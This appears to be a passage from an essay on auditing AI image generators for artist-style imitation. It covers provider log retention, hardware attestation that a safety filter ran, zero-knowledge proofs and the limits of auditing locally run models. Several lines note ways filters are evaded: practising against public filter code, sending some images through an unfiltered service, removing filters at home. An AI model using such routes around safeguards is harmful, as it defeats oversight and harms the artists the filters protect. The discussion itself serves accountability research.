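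Few illustrators could fight for logs on this scale, and many logs would be deleted before they started. Ansari reports that OpenAI's developer platform keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days. A regulator who wanted to use logs would have to tell providers in advance what to keep and for how long. To help the illustrator, the logs would have to include the pictures, since a prompt alone doesn't show whether the result looked like her work. Keeping more would expose more of users' private requests, so it would make sense to have an independent examiner search the logs and release only counts.

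### Proving which filter ran

A company could also prove that it ran a particular filter without showing anyone its model. The most practical method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor that even the computer's own operating system can't read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents that write text. For an image service, it would work like this:

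1. The company publishes the code of its filter and loads it into the protected area. The hardware computes a hash of the code, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single line.
2. The company adds its private model, which nobody outside can inspect.
3. When a request arrives, the program runs the model and the filter. It then computes a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), from the request *x* and the finished picture *r*.
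4. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes with a key that the company can't copy.
5. Anyone with the request, the picture and the published code can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

Jin and colleagues tried altering the filter's code, the signed document and the response, and the check caught every attempt. Running inside the protected area made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing added a tenth of a second. The computer they rented cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the protected area needs a lot of memory. An image service already pays for expensive processors, so its costs might rise by a smaller proportion.

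The researchers stress that their proof does not establish safety. One of the filters they used caught only 54% of unsafe text, and a signature would not improve that rate. Because the filter's code has to be public, people can also practise getting past it. In their experiment, the language model ran on an outside service, so the proof covered the filter but not the model's weights.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a proof that covers the weights too. The system hashes the weights once at startup, then signs a record that ties them to the input, the hidden instructions and the output. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) presents a less advanced design, demonstrated only on simulated hardware, and leaves a test on real hardware for later.

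All these proofs require trust in whoever makes or runs the hardware, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. Jin and colleagues relied on Amazon's system. If Amazon used the same system to vouch for its own image generator, the proof would require trust in Amazon.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model. For the largest models, however, generating the proof takes orders of magnitude more computing than is practical for a commercial service.

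None of the four providers Ansari examined offered either kind of proof with its AI models. Nvidia's newer data-centre processors already support protected computing, and Google rents out protected machines, so Ansari blames the delay in hardware proof on commercial decisions rather than missing technology. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

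Even a perfect proof would go to the user who asked for the imitation, who has no reason to check it, while the illustrator never sees the picture. A company could also attach proofs to some pictures and send others through an unfiltered service. To protect the illustrator, a regulator would have to require a proof for every picture and collect samples from ordinary accounts. It would also need to approve each new version of the filter, because adding one artist's name to a list inside the measured code would change the hash.

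### When users run the model themselves

A downloaded model is easier to audit in some ways. Its published weights stay the same, so the auditor doesn't need to repeat the test after an update. The auditor can also run 30,000 trials without anyone's permission and probe whether an erased style remains in the model.

But the results describe only the published file, not what people do with it. When people run the model on their own computers, their requests don't pass through a provider's servers, so no provider logs them. Removing a filter at home doesn't produce a signed record either. If the company published the March model's weights, the association could still check whether a site that shares adapters deletes those trained on the illustrator's pictures, but it couldn't count the pictures people make at home.
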